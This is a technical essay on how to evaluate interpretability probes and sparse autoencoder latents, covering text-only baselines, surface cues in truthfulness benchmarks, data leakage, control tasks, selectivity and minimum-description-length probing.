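Researchers often test probes for truthfulness on published benchmarks of true and false answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked whether such benchmarks give the label away. They described each text by six numbers: how many negation words it contains, whether it opens with one, its rate of hedging words such as "probably", its word count, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. The text was the answer alone or, in some benchmarks, the claim or question alone. They fitted a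 logistic regression to these numbers and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. In paired datasets, they kept both answers to a question in the same fold.

| Benchmark | What the label records | AUROC from six features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | whether an answer is correct or hallucinated | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | the same, for medical answers | 0.821 |
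| TruthfulQA | whether an answer is true or a common falsehood | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| FEVER | whether evidence supports a claim | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | whether the answer to a question is yes | 0.525 |
| PIQA | which way of doing an everyday task works | 0.509 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.500 |

In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Removing the features for length, word length and vocabulary lowers the AUROC from 0.973 to 0.544. A probe that scores 0.95 on this benchmark may be detecting only a representation of length.

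The main cue in TruthfulQA is negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. The cue is partly legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and a denial is often the right answer. But it still makes it harder to show that a direction represents truth in general.

Namjoo and colleagues also showed that trained classifiers use these cues. They trained logistic regressions on TruthfulQA, using the frozen representations of nine models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer and contained negations and a hedge. With activations from Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier picked the true answer in 26.7% of pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so this classifier was following the cues to the wrong answer. On 131 pairs written without attention to style, it got 63.4%.

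The researchers then cleaned the training data by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the surface difference and refitting the classifier, until its AUROC was no higher than 0.53. They put back any pairs that didn't push it above that limit, ending with 476 of the original 790. Trained on these, the Llama probe got 45.0% of the reversed pairs right and 61.1% of the natural ones. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs gave only 24.2% on the reversed pairs, so the smaller training set did not explain the improvement. The improvement on reversed pairs was statistically significant for five of the nine models.

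Even after cleaning, the Llama probe scored below 50%, which suggests that other cues remained. A low score from six chosen features can't rule out cues that those features don't capture, and a check that uses only the answers will miss cues that depend on the question.

### Latents that match for the wrong reason

SAEs face the same problem when researchers use labels to choose a latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports two examples from a study of 113 classification datasets. In one, the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers had recorded activations only at the last token of each text, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

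The probe trained on raw activations learned the same shortcut. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran this ordinary logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. The problem was easier to notice with the SAE because its latents already had descriptions and examples to look at, but comparing the two scores would not have revealed it.

The task in the other dataset was to identify headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency. The best latent reached an AUROC of 0.782, although its description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". This case is less clear, because the description may be wrong. In the same study, a latent that detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had a description about the names of researchers. Editing the numbers in the headlines and measuring the latent again would help show whether it responds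 to numbers or has the wrong description.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind. They compared written-out reasoning with ordinary web text and took the 100 latents whose activation differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each latent into the web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting small effects. For each of 248 of the remaining latents, a language model found both non-reasoning texts that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

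Ma and colleagues also give a reason SAEs might favour simple cues. Suppose reasoning adds 1 to an activation along the direction for the word "wait", and a further component of length 1 spread over 100 other directions, about 0.1 in each. If the dictionary contains all these directions and they are at right angles, a sparsity penalty with λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.2 from every value and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" direction keeps a value of 0.8, while nearly all of the spread-out component is removed. This is a simplified model of an SAE.

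The experiment is good evidence against calling these latents "reasoning features". It is weaker evidence that SAEs are worse than probes, because Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples only to SAE latents. A probe trained on the same two sets of text might have failed just as often.

### Measuring the gain over text alone

The simplest protection is to train a classifier on the text and subtract its score:

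gain = score from activations − best score from text alone

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this measure, and counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common class. On AxBench, the gain over the word counter is 0.028 for difference-in-means and 0.003 for label-selected latents. For latents with their existing names it is −0.219, but that comparison is unfair because the word counter had 144 labels and the latents had none. A search for the words in the latent's description would be a fairer baseline.

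The text classifier should be as strong as possible. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a good method for building one to compare with probes that detect unsafe prompts. The researchers tried classifiers based on single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone, using the same data splits as the probe, and kept the best one. They used TF-IDF, a common weighting that gives rare words more weight than common ones.

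A weak baseline makes a method's gain look larger. On a sentiment test in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe transferred from another model scored 0.952. A TF-IDF classifier scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with all of them, so the probe's gain is 0.116 or 0.048, depending on how many labels the baseline uses.

A probe's gain over a text-only baseline can considerably change how we read its score. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Chance is 10%, but TF-IDF reached 54.6%, so the activations added nine points. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF detected sycophantic responses from a Gemma model with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, and probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. When text alone scores 0.97, even a perfect probe could add no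 more than 0.03, so a small gain there means the test can't separate the methods and the researcher needs harder data.

The gain also needs an error margin. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026), Jafar, Ghani and colleagues predicted from a model's activations whether it was about to answer a question wrongly. On medical questions, a probe on the full activations scored 0.627 and TF-IDF scored 0.582. The gain of 0.045 had a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.109, so it could be zero. SAE latents scored 0.635, which was not clearly better than the probe. On questions about a given passage, TF-IDF scored only 0.547, against 0.763 for the probe and 0.721 for the SAE. The passage questions are therefore much better for comparing full activations with SAE latents, although the interval for their difference still included zero.

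### Repairing the texts and the splits

Minimal pairs are texts that differ only in the concept, such as "I thought this movie was wonderful" and "I thought this movie was terrible". They hold topic and length fixed, but a word counter can still predict the label from the adjective if that adjective was in its training data. The test pairs therefore need adjectives that were not in the training data. A word counter trained on "wonderful" but not "superb" has no information about "superb", while a language model may represent the two words similarly.

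A stricter design removes the cue from the positive examples and keeps it in the negative ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested features for reasoning relations on new paragraphs that kept the relation but none of its usual cue words. The matching negatives used such words in ordinary content. All methods scored the same passages, with features and thresholds fixed in advance.

When the two classes come from different sources, researchers should also give them the same formatting. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), this lowered a probe's score on a caption dataset from 0.996 to 0.730. A similar fix for AxBench would be to have one model write both the positive and negative examples.

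The way researchers split the data can also cause leakage. If questions about the same person appear in both training and test data, a probe can learn facts about that person instead of the concept. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares a small neural network probe with a perturbation-based method at detecting wrong answers about scientists. For the Mistral model, a random split gave the probe an AUROC of 0.867 and the perturbation method 0.846. When all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split, the probe fell to 0.681 and the perturbation method to 0.824, so the random split had made the weaker method look better. The same precaution applies to texts that share a template, a source document or a base problem.

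A leaky split can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training example most similar to a test example had the opposite label. The probe's accuracy in one layer was 24.4%, compared with 56% when both versions stayed on the same side of the split.

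Keeping whole datasets apart is stricter still, but datasets can overlap. Jafar and colleagues checked every pair of their nine medical datasets for similar character sequences and short phrases. They found 29 near-duplicates, including paraphrased patient cases, between two datasets derived from the same medical exam questions. An exact text match had caught none of them. When they held out both datasets together, the average scores barely changed, so the duplicates had probably not inflated the original result.

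## How much the probe itself contributes

Even on clean test data, a probe's score can come from the probe rather than the language model. A probe is a small model with its own parameters, so training can teach it a rule that the language model never learned. Suppose a layer's activations encode which word is at each position but nothing about sentiment. A flexible probe can still learn from labelled examples that "superb", "delightful" and 500 other words are positive, and it will score well on any new text that uses them. That score comes mostly from the probe and its labels. Researchers call a probe more expressive if it can learn more rules of this kind.

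Testing on held-out data exposes the crudest memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes, small networks with 1,024 hidden units, had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time in training. On test data, 426 of them (72%) did so less than 10% of the time. But the list of positive words would pass such a test, because the same words appear in the training and test texts.

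### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure this kind of memorisation. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. In this task, a probe takes the activation at one word and predicts which of 45 tags (noun, adverb and so on) the word has in its sentence.

To make the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every "cat" might become an adverb and every "quickly" a noun, whatever the sentence. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks. Then they trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on other sentences. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. For a word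 that was not in the training data, it has to guess. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results on ELMo's first layer were as follows, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
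| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The larger probe could have reached 97.3% through heavy memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task, which suggests that most of the extra capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, hardly helped. Dropping 40% of units lowered the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

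The linear probe also memorised enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right, so choosing a linear probe does not by itself resolve the concern about expressivity.

Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers. This is closer to comparing raw activations with SAE latents, because the probe stays the same while its input changes. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's part of speech. The 0.6-point lead is therefore poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

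### Does the control isolate the probe?

A control task has random labels, so the premise is that only the probe can learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) encountered a problem with this premise in *Probing via Prompting*. They replaced the classifier on GPT-2's activations with a trained prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens, which is placed before the text and makes GPT-2 itself output the label.

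The probes were first tested on a copy of GPT-2 with its parameters reset to random values, so that it had learned nothing from text. The prompting probe tagged 13.1% of words correctly, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. A probe with a hidden layer reached 47.9% and logistic regression 38.8%. By this measure, the prompting probe learns the least by itself. But on the control task with the trained GPT-2, it appeared to memorise best, scoring 74.48% against 69.58% for the hidden-layer probe and 48.75% for logistic regression.

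To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random model too. Accuracy fell to 7.66% for prompting, 45.71% for the hidden-layer probe and 35.76% for logistic regression. If the control measured only the probe, these scores should not have depended on the model.

This is because the activations contain the word's identity but not its random tag, and a trained model makes that identity easier to read. The control score therefore measures the probe and the representation together. The test on the random model also has a weakness, because a prefix works through GPT-2's layers, and scrambling those layers disables the probe as well as the representation it probes. Neither ranking shows conclusively which probe learns least by itself.

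This affects any comparison with an SAE. If latents score lower than raw activations on a control task, the classifier may have had less capacity, or the SAE may have lost some information about the word's identity.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that nobody should weaken a probe in the first place. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

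I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(T | R) on the true distribution. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and the probe with the lowest error gives the tightest bound. For English tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a probe on BERT, an early language model, had an error of 0.23 bits, which gives an estimate of 3.38 bits. A weaker probe with an error of 1 bit would give 2.61 bits, a worse estimate of the same quantity. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

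Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, such as "love" being a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. A lookup table solves the control task perfectly, so maximising selectivity means preferring probes that memorise poorly, although remembering words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had observed that a flexible probe often wrongly tagged words like "Systems" in company names as plural names, and took this as a hint that the probe was combining separate cues into a category of its own. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the flexible probe was more accurate overall, and so less likely to mislead.

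They accept that a perfect probe would teach us about English and nothing about BERT. Different sentences give different activations, so a perfect probe could recover the sentence from the activations, which therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the text does. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, but leave open how to measure this.

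For SAEs the consequence is even sharper. An SAE computes its latents z from the activation h, and processing can lose information but never add any:

I(T; z) ≤ I(T; h)

By this standard, an SAE can at best tie with raw activations, and we know this without running an experiment. Any advantage the latents have must be that a person or a simple classifier can read the concept from them more easily, and it shows only when the classifier is limited.

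In practice, even a strong probe's estimate reflects only what the probe learned from finite data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a table of fixed word vectors that in theory can't contain more information about the tags than BERT's activations. In six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) accepts the aim of estimating mutual information but still recommends a control, because prediction error alone is a poor guide to which probe estimates it best.

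### Counting the cost of learning in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of how easily a probe extracts a property. Imagine a sender who has all the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps, because the sender needs few bits for a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly, but the receiver needs the probe too. In the simplest scheme, the total is

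L = L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, θ)

where L(θ) is the cost of sending the probe's parameters θ and the sum is the cost of the labels yᵢ given the activations hᵢ. Memorising random tags needs many precisely set parameters, so a probe that does it well is expensive to send. The variational code, one of two versions that Voita and Titov use, refines this scheme by spending fewer bits on parameters whose exact value doesn't matter.

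Their other version, the online code, avoids sending parameters at all. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far, then use it to encode the next block. With K possible labels, a first block of t₁ examples and S blocks in total, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1, θᵢ), for i from 1 to S−1

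where θᵢ are the parameters after training on the first i blocks. Take eight reviews with two possible labels. The first two labels cost 1 bit each. If a probe trained on them is still guessing, the next two also cost 1 bit each. If the probe then gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.8, they cost 0.32 bits each. The total is 5.3 bits, against 8 with no probe. A probe that had found the rule after two examples would have needed fewer.

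On ELMo, description length separated the real tags from the random ones where accuracy failed to. In the embedding layer, before any context enters, a large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code was much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order for the two tasks eight times, and description length never did.

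In the same data, selectivity and description length also favour different layers of ELMo. With this probe, selectivity was higher on the second layer (7.9, against 5.6 on the first), but the online code for the real tags was shorter on the first (96 kilobits, against 115 on the second). Real tags are easier to learn from the first layer, but so are random ones, which lowers its selectivity. A researcher comparing SAE latents with raw activations could meet the same conflict, and should decide beforehand whether what matters is how easy real labels are to learn or how hard random ones are.

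The online code is the better choice in most cases. It needs only an ordinary probe trained repeatedly, while the variational code needs a special probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which online codes gave tighter estimates and tracked generalisation more closely. Voita and Titov found that the two codes mostly agreed. They disagreed, for example, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer than for a network with random weights (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

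### Two controls for position

Assigning random tags to words is only one way to build a control. A good control keeps whatever the probe might exploit and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) deals with a case where the probe might have exploited position in the text.

In one experiment, researchers had a model reason step by step about a question, took the activation at one token of that reasoning, and copied it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe predicted from the copied activation whether the second run's answer was correct, with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25 tasks for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

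Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well using only their position. For example, suppose 30% of activations in the first half succeed and 10% in the second, and each half has the same number of activations. A probe that uses only which half an activation is in would have an AUROC of about 0.66.

In the origin control, every activation at a given position gets the same random label for all questions, so position 12 might always be labelled a success and position 13 always a failure. A probe can learn this only by working out the position and memorising its label. For LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.615, so the probe could do this to some extent, but not well enough to explain the AUROC of 0.836.

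In the within-position control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but successes are assigned to questions at random. A probe that had learned only that earlier positions succeed more often would do about as well on these labels as on the real ones. The average was 0.552, so differences in success rate between positions can't explain the result either.

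A puzzle about tracking three swapped objects shows why both controls are useful. The probe for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had an AUROC of 0.802 on this task. The origin control reached 0.711, so the probe could read position quite well, and with this control alone the result would have looked doubtful. But the within-position control reached only 0.532, so knowing the position hardly helped to predict the real labels.

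Neither control rules out a probe that only recognises easy questions, because both break the link between the label and the question. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related design on synthetic tasks, moving whole sequences of labels from one input to another. This preserves the labels' positions and how they follow one another, and the control probes scored no better than position alone allows.

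### Choosing latents is a form of capacity too

Someone who picks one latent and a threshold seems to use hardly any probe. But the researcher has used labels to search a large dictionary, and that search can also fit the labels. We can measure its size by the number of bits needed to state the choice. Picking one of 131,072 latents takes log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. For 16 latents, whose order doesn't matter, the number is

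log₂ (131,072 choose 16) ≈ 16 × 17 − log₂(16!) ≈ 272 − 44 = 228 bits

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 16 or 128 latents chosen by the difference in mean activation, from dictionaries of three sizes. The cost of naming the choice is:

| Dictionary size | 1 latent | 16 latents | 128 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14 bits | 180 bits | 1,075 bits |
| 131,072 | 17 bits | 228 bits | 1,460 bits |
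| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 276 bits | 1,844 bits |

Selecting more latents adds far more to the number of bits needed to name them than searching a larger dictionary does. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so AxBench's 144 training labels carry at most 144 bits. Naming 16 latents out of 131,072 would take more bits than listing those labels. A probe that uses only one latent has little room to memorise the labels.

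A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and an offset. It is tempting to say that it has thousands of parameters against 17 bits and declare the latent far simpler. However, a weight is a real number, and its cost depends on how precisely it has to be stated. In Voita and Titov's simplest scheme, m parameters cost

L(θ) = −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ)

where α is a prior density, which both sides agree on in advance and which gives likely values a lower cost, and ε is the precision. Halving ε adds one bit per parameter, or 3,585 bits here, without necessarily changing a single prediction. A penalty on large weights restrains the probe without changing the number of weights. So the cost of the dense probe can be almost anything until someone fixes a prior and a precision.

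The selection count assumes that every latent is equally likely to be chosen. But a latent that is silent on all the training texts can never be chosen, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) warns that choosing by mean difference can favour latents with large values over ones that discriminate better. Either effect makes the real search narrower than 17 bits. The usual top-16 rule also scores each latent separately, so it never tries most combinations. On the other hand, the count omits the weights that a classifier later fits to the 16 latents.

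A fairer measure is the number of ways each method could label the 144 training texts. One latent can split them at no more than 145 points, with either side as the positive class, so the whole dictionary of 131,072 latents can produce at most 131,072 × 290 labellings, or about 25 bits. A dense linear probe with 3,584 weights can normally produce all 2¹⁴⁴ labellings, because it has more weights than texts. By this measure the probe is much more flexible, at least without a penalty on its weights.

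The online code is even better for comparing methods because its length depends only on predictions, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how many bits to assign to a weight or a choice of latent. For the SAE, the researcher repeats the search for latents after every block, using only the labels sent so far. If a large dictionary keeps producing latents that match those labels by chance and fail on the next block, the code gets longer. The dictionary itself adds nothing to the code length, since its training used no labels and the sender and receiver already have it.

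Flexibility in training does not by itself inflate a test score. A latent that fits random labels by chance has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on independent texts. A large search raises the reported score only if the score comes from the same texts that guided the search, or if a chance fit carries over because training and test texts share words, templates or sources. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made relatively little difference to test scores, which is evidence against lucky selection as a main cause of their results. They also found that using more latents helped, but this is harder to interpret because more latents give the probe both more information and more flexibility.

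A probe that uses many latents can also hide differences between dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested this on synthetic data with planted features. Probes that could use 16 latents detected a single planted feature with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the average similarity between latents and planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

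One way to make the comparison fairer is to search both sides in the same way. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used labels to pick the best feature from an SAE and, by the same procedure, the best of a set of raw coordinates. The raw coordinate had the higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. The settings overlap, so the 18 results are not independent, and the two candidate pools differed in size. Still, the procedure selected an existing feature or coordinate instead of fitting thousands of weights, so the greater flexibility of a dense probe can't explain why the SAE scored lower.

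### Running one control task on both representations

To apply Hewitt and Liang's idea to a comparison between raw activations and latents, we need to assign random labels to something that appears in both the training and test texts. If each text gets its own random label instead, every method should score 50% on an independent test set. That checks the pipeline for errors but is a poor measure of the probe's capacity.

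For sentiment, the adjective is a natural unit for assigning control labels. A test could use 100 positive and 100 negative adjectives, each placed in ten sentence templates, six for training and four for testing. The real label is the adjective's sentiment. The control label is A for a random half of the positive adjectives and a random half of the negative ones, and B for the rest. Each adjective keeps its control label in all ten templates, so a probe can predict that label by recognising the adjective and remembering its label, but not from sentiment.

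Both methods then receive the same activations, recorded at the adjective. One uses them directly, and the other first passes them through the SAE. They should use the same type of classifier where possible, which is a large enough problem to need its own treatment. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. The researcher reruns every step that uses labels, including the choice of latents, the threshold and the penalty. Keeping the latent chosen for real sentiment would defeat the purpose, because it would score about 50% on the control labels however large the search had been. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes similar care in cross-validation and repeats the selection of latents inside each training fold.
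2. The researcher draws the random labels many times and reports the spread as well as the average. *Refit the Probe* used ten shuffles with three versions of each model.
3. A further test set contains new adjectives. Control accuracy there should be 50%, and anything reliably higher means that information is leaking. The real score on these adjectives shows what each method has learned beyond a word list.

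Skipping the first step can produce false positives even in a small search. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) simulated data with no effect to find, picked the best of eight candidate models, and tested its score against shuffled labels. The test reported an effect 24% of the time when it refitted only the winning model to the shuffled labels, but 4% of the time when it repeated the whole search for each shuffle. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) takes the same precaution with 1,089 candidate locations in a language model, recomputing the best score over all of them for every shuffle. An SAE search has over a hundred times as many candidates.

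Difference-in-means can use the same control labels, although its capacity can't be adjusted. If its direction comes from a separate set of texts, the control should also include random directions, as in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), because random labels and random directions can give scores with quite different spreads.

Suppose the dictionary has, for each adjective, a latent that is active only on that adjective. A classifier that uses k of these latents, all for adjectives labelled A, predicts A when one of them is active and B otherwise. It correctly classifies k of the 100 A adjectives and all 100 B adjectives, so its accuracy is (100 + k)/200. This is 50.5% with one latent, 58% with 16, and 100% with 100. An SAE probe with 128 latents could therefore memorise the entire control task, so a sparse probe is not necessarily selective.

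If both methods do well on the real task with familiar adjectives, the control scores have these readings:

| Control score, raw activations | Control score, latents | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | Memorised adjectives can't explain either real score. |
| High | Near 50% | The raw probe may owe a small lead to memorised adjectives. |
| Near 50% | High | The chosen latents may include many that stand for single words. |
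| High | High | Familiar adjectives can't separate the methods, so the new ones have to. |

When one method has a high control score, the researcher can restrict it with a stronger penalty or fewer latents until the two control scores are about equal, then compare the real scores again. If the lead remains, it is unlikely to come from memorising. A high control score shows that the method could have memorised on the real task, but not that it did. The new adjectives provide a more direct check.

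Li and colleagues' objection still applies when only the latents score near 50%. The SAE may have discarded the difference between "superb" and "delightful", in which case the low score is weak evidence about the classifier. Running the raw-activation probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ would help to check this. Because ĥ has as many coordinates as h and the probe is the same, a drop in the control score would mean that the SAE has lost or obscured word identity. If the score stays high, the information survived and the low latent score comes from using only a few latents.

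A control task also can't detect the shortcuts from the previous section. A probe that responds only to exclamation marks would score well on reviews where exclamation marks accompany praise and 50% on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this is too strong when a surface cue is correlated with the property. The control task therefore needs to be paired with a text-only baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this, using shuffled labels to check the link between labels and activations and a separate classifier to measure how well the surface text predicts the labels.

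## Equally strong classifiers for both representations

The result of a comparison also depends on how well each side's classifier can use the information it receives. For example, a long review might have one sentence of praise in the middle. A probe on the last token's activation can detect the praise only if the model has carried that information to the end of the text, while a probe that uses every token can find it where it occurs. If the SAE gets the every-token probe and the raw activations get the last-token probe, the SAE may score higher even if both represent sentiment equally well. The number of latents, the layer, the penalty on large weights and the amount of tuning can bias a comparison in the same way.

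### A toolkit with and without SAE probes

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of this kind. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included judging whether a text mentions a living room and whether a headline appeared on the front page. They recorded activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and trained classifiers on up to 1,024 examples per task.

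They trained five classifiers on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main axes of variation, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (a large set of small decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held out from training). For the SAEs, they used only logistic regression, on 16 or 128 latents from each of three dictionaries, for six SAE probes in total.

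Kantamneni and colleagues tried five types of classifier on raw activations and one on SAE latents, but logistic regression was most often the best of the five, so the other four probably added little. A more serious concern is that they chose layer 20 because the raw-activation probes did best there, and the SAE probes might have done better elsewhere. However, they favored the SAE probes by choosing the dictionaries and the numbers of latents partly by test scores, which they acknowledge as a slight leak. For each dictionary size, they took the version with the most active latents per token because it gave the best probes. The SAEs that did best as classifiers were therefore the least sparse, although sparsity is supposed to make latents interpretable.

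Their main measure is the value of adding SAE probes to a researcher's existing toolkit:

gain = (test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes) − (test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines alone)

With or without SAE probes in the toolkit, the chosen method is the one with the highest validation AUROC. Suppose logistic regression on raw activations scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The SAE probe is chosen when it is available, so the gain in test AUROC from adding it is −0.02.

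Choosing the SAE probe by test score would make the SAE look better than it is. Suppose all six SAE probes have a true AUROC of 0.88, the same as the baseline, and each test score has a chance error with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the highest of the six scores would average about 0.905, an apparent advantage of 0.025. The six probes share the same test texts, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it always favours the side with more candidates. Choosing by validation score avoids this because chance errors in the test scores don't affect which probe is chosen.

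The rule measures whether SAE probes add anything, so an SAE probe that matched the baseline on every task would have a gain of zero. Someone might still prefer it, since 16 named latents are easier to inspect than 3,584 weights. Extra candidates also raise the chance of a misleading validation score, which could hurt the toolkit with SAEs. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes and baselines directly, without the rule, the SAE probes did worse on average.

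With plenty of clean, balanced data, the rule chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

### Four harder settings

A large, clean training set leaves little room for a better representation to help. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested conditions where they expected latents that already stand for concepts to be an advantage:

| Setting | What they varied | How they compared the methods | Result for SAE probes |
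|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | toolkit rule | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | toolkit rule | no average gain |
| Label noise | 11 levels, from 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | worse on average |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | one SAE probe against logistic regression | worse on average |

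Kantamneni and colleagues dropped the toolkit rule for label noise and distribution shift because validation scores are unreliable there. Flipped labels corrupt the validation data too, and ordinary validation texts don't resemble the altered test texts. Validation scores were also unhelpful with very few examples, because most methods scored perfectly. Ties went to the SAE, so the rule often chose SAE probes without evidence that they were better.

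The results for scarce data, imbalance and noise also held on Llama-3.1-8B. Across eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model, newer designs produced slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The living-room task shows why SAE probes can fail under distribution shift. One latent detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. To test whether irrelevant latents also contributed to the failure, they had a language model rank eight latents by their descriptions and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another, and did not help on a third. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so choosing better among the eight latents would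 not have fixed the probe.

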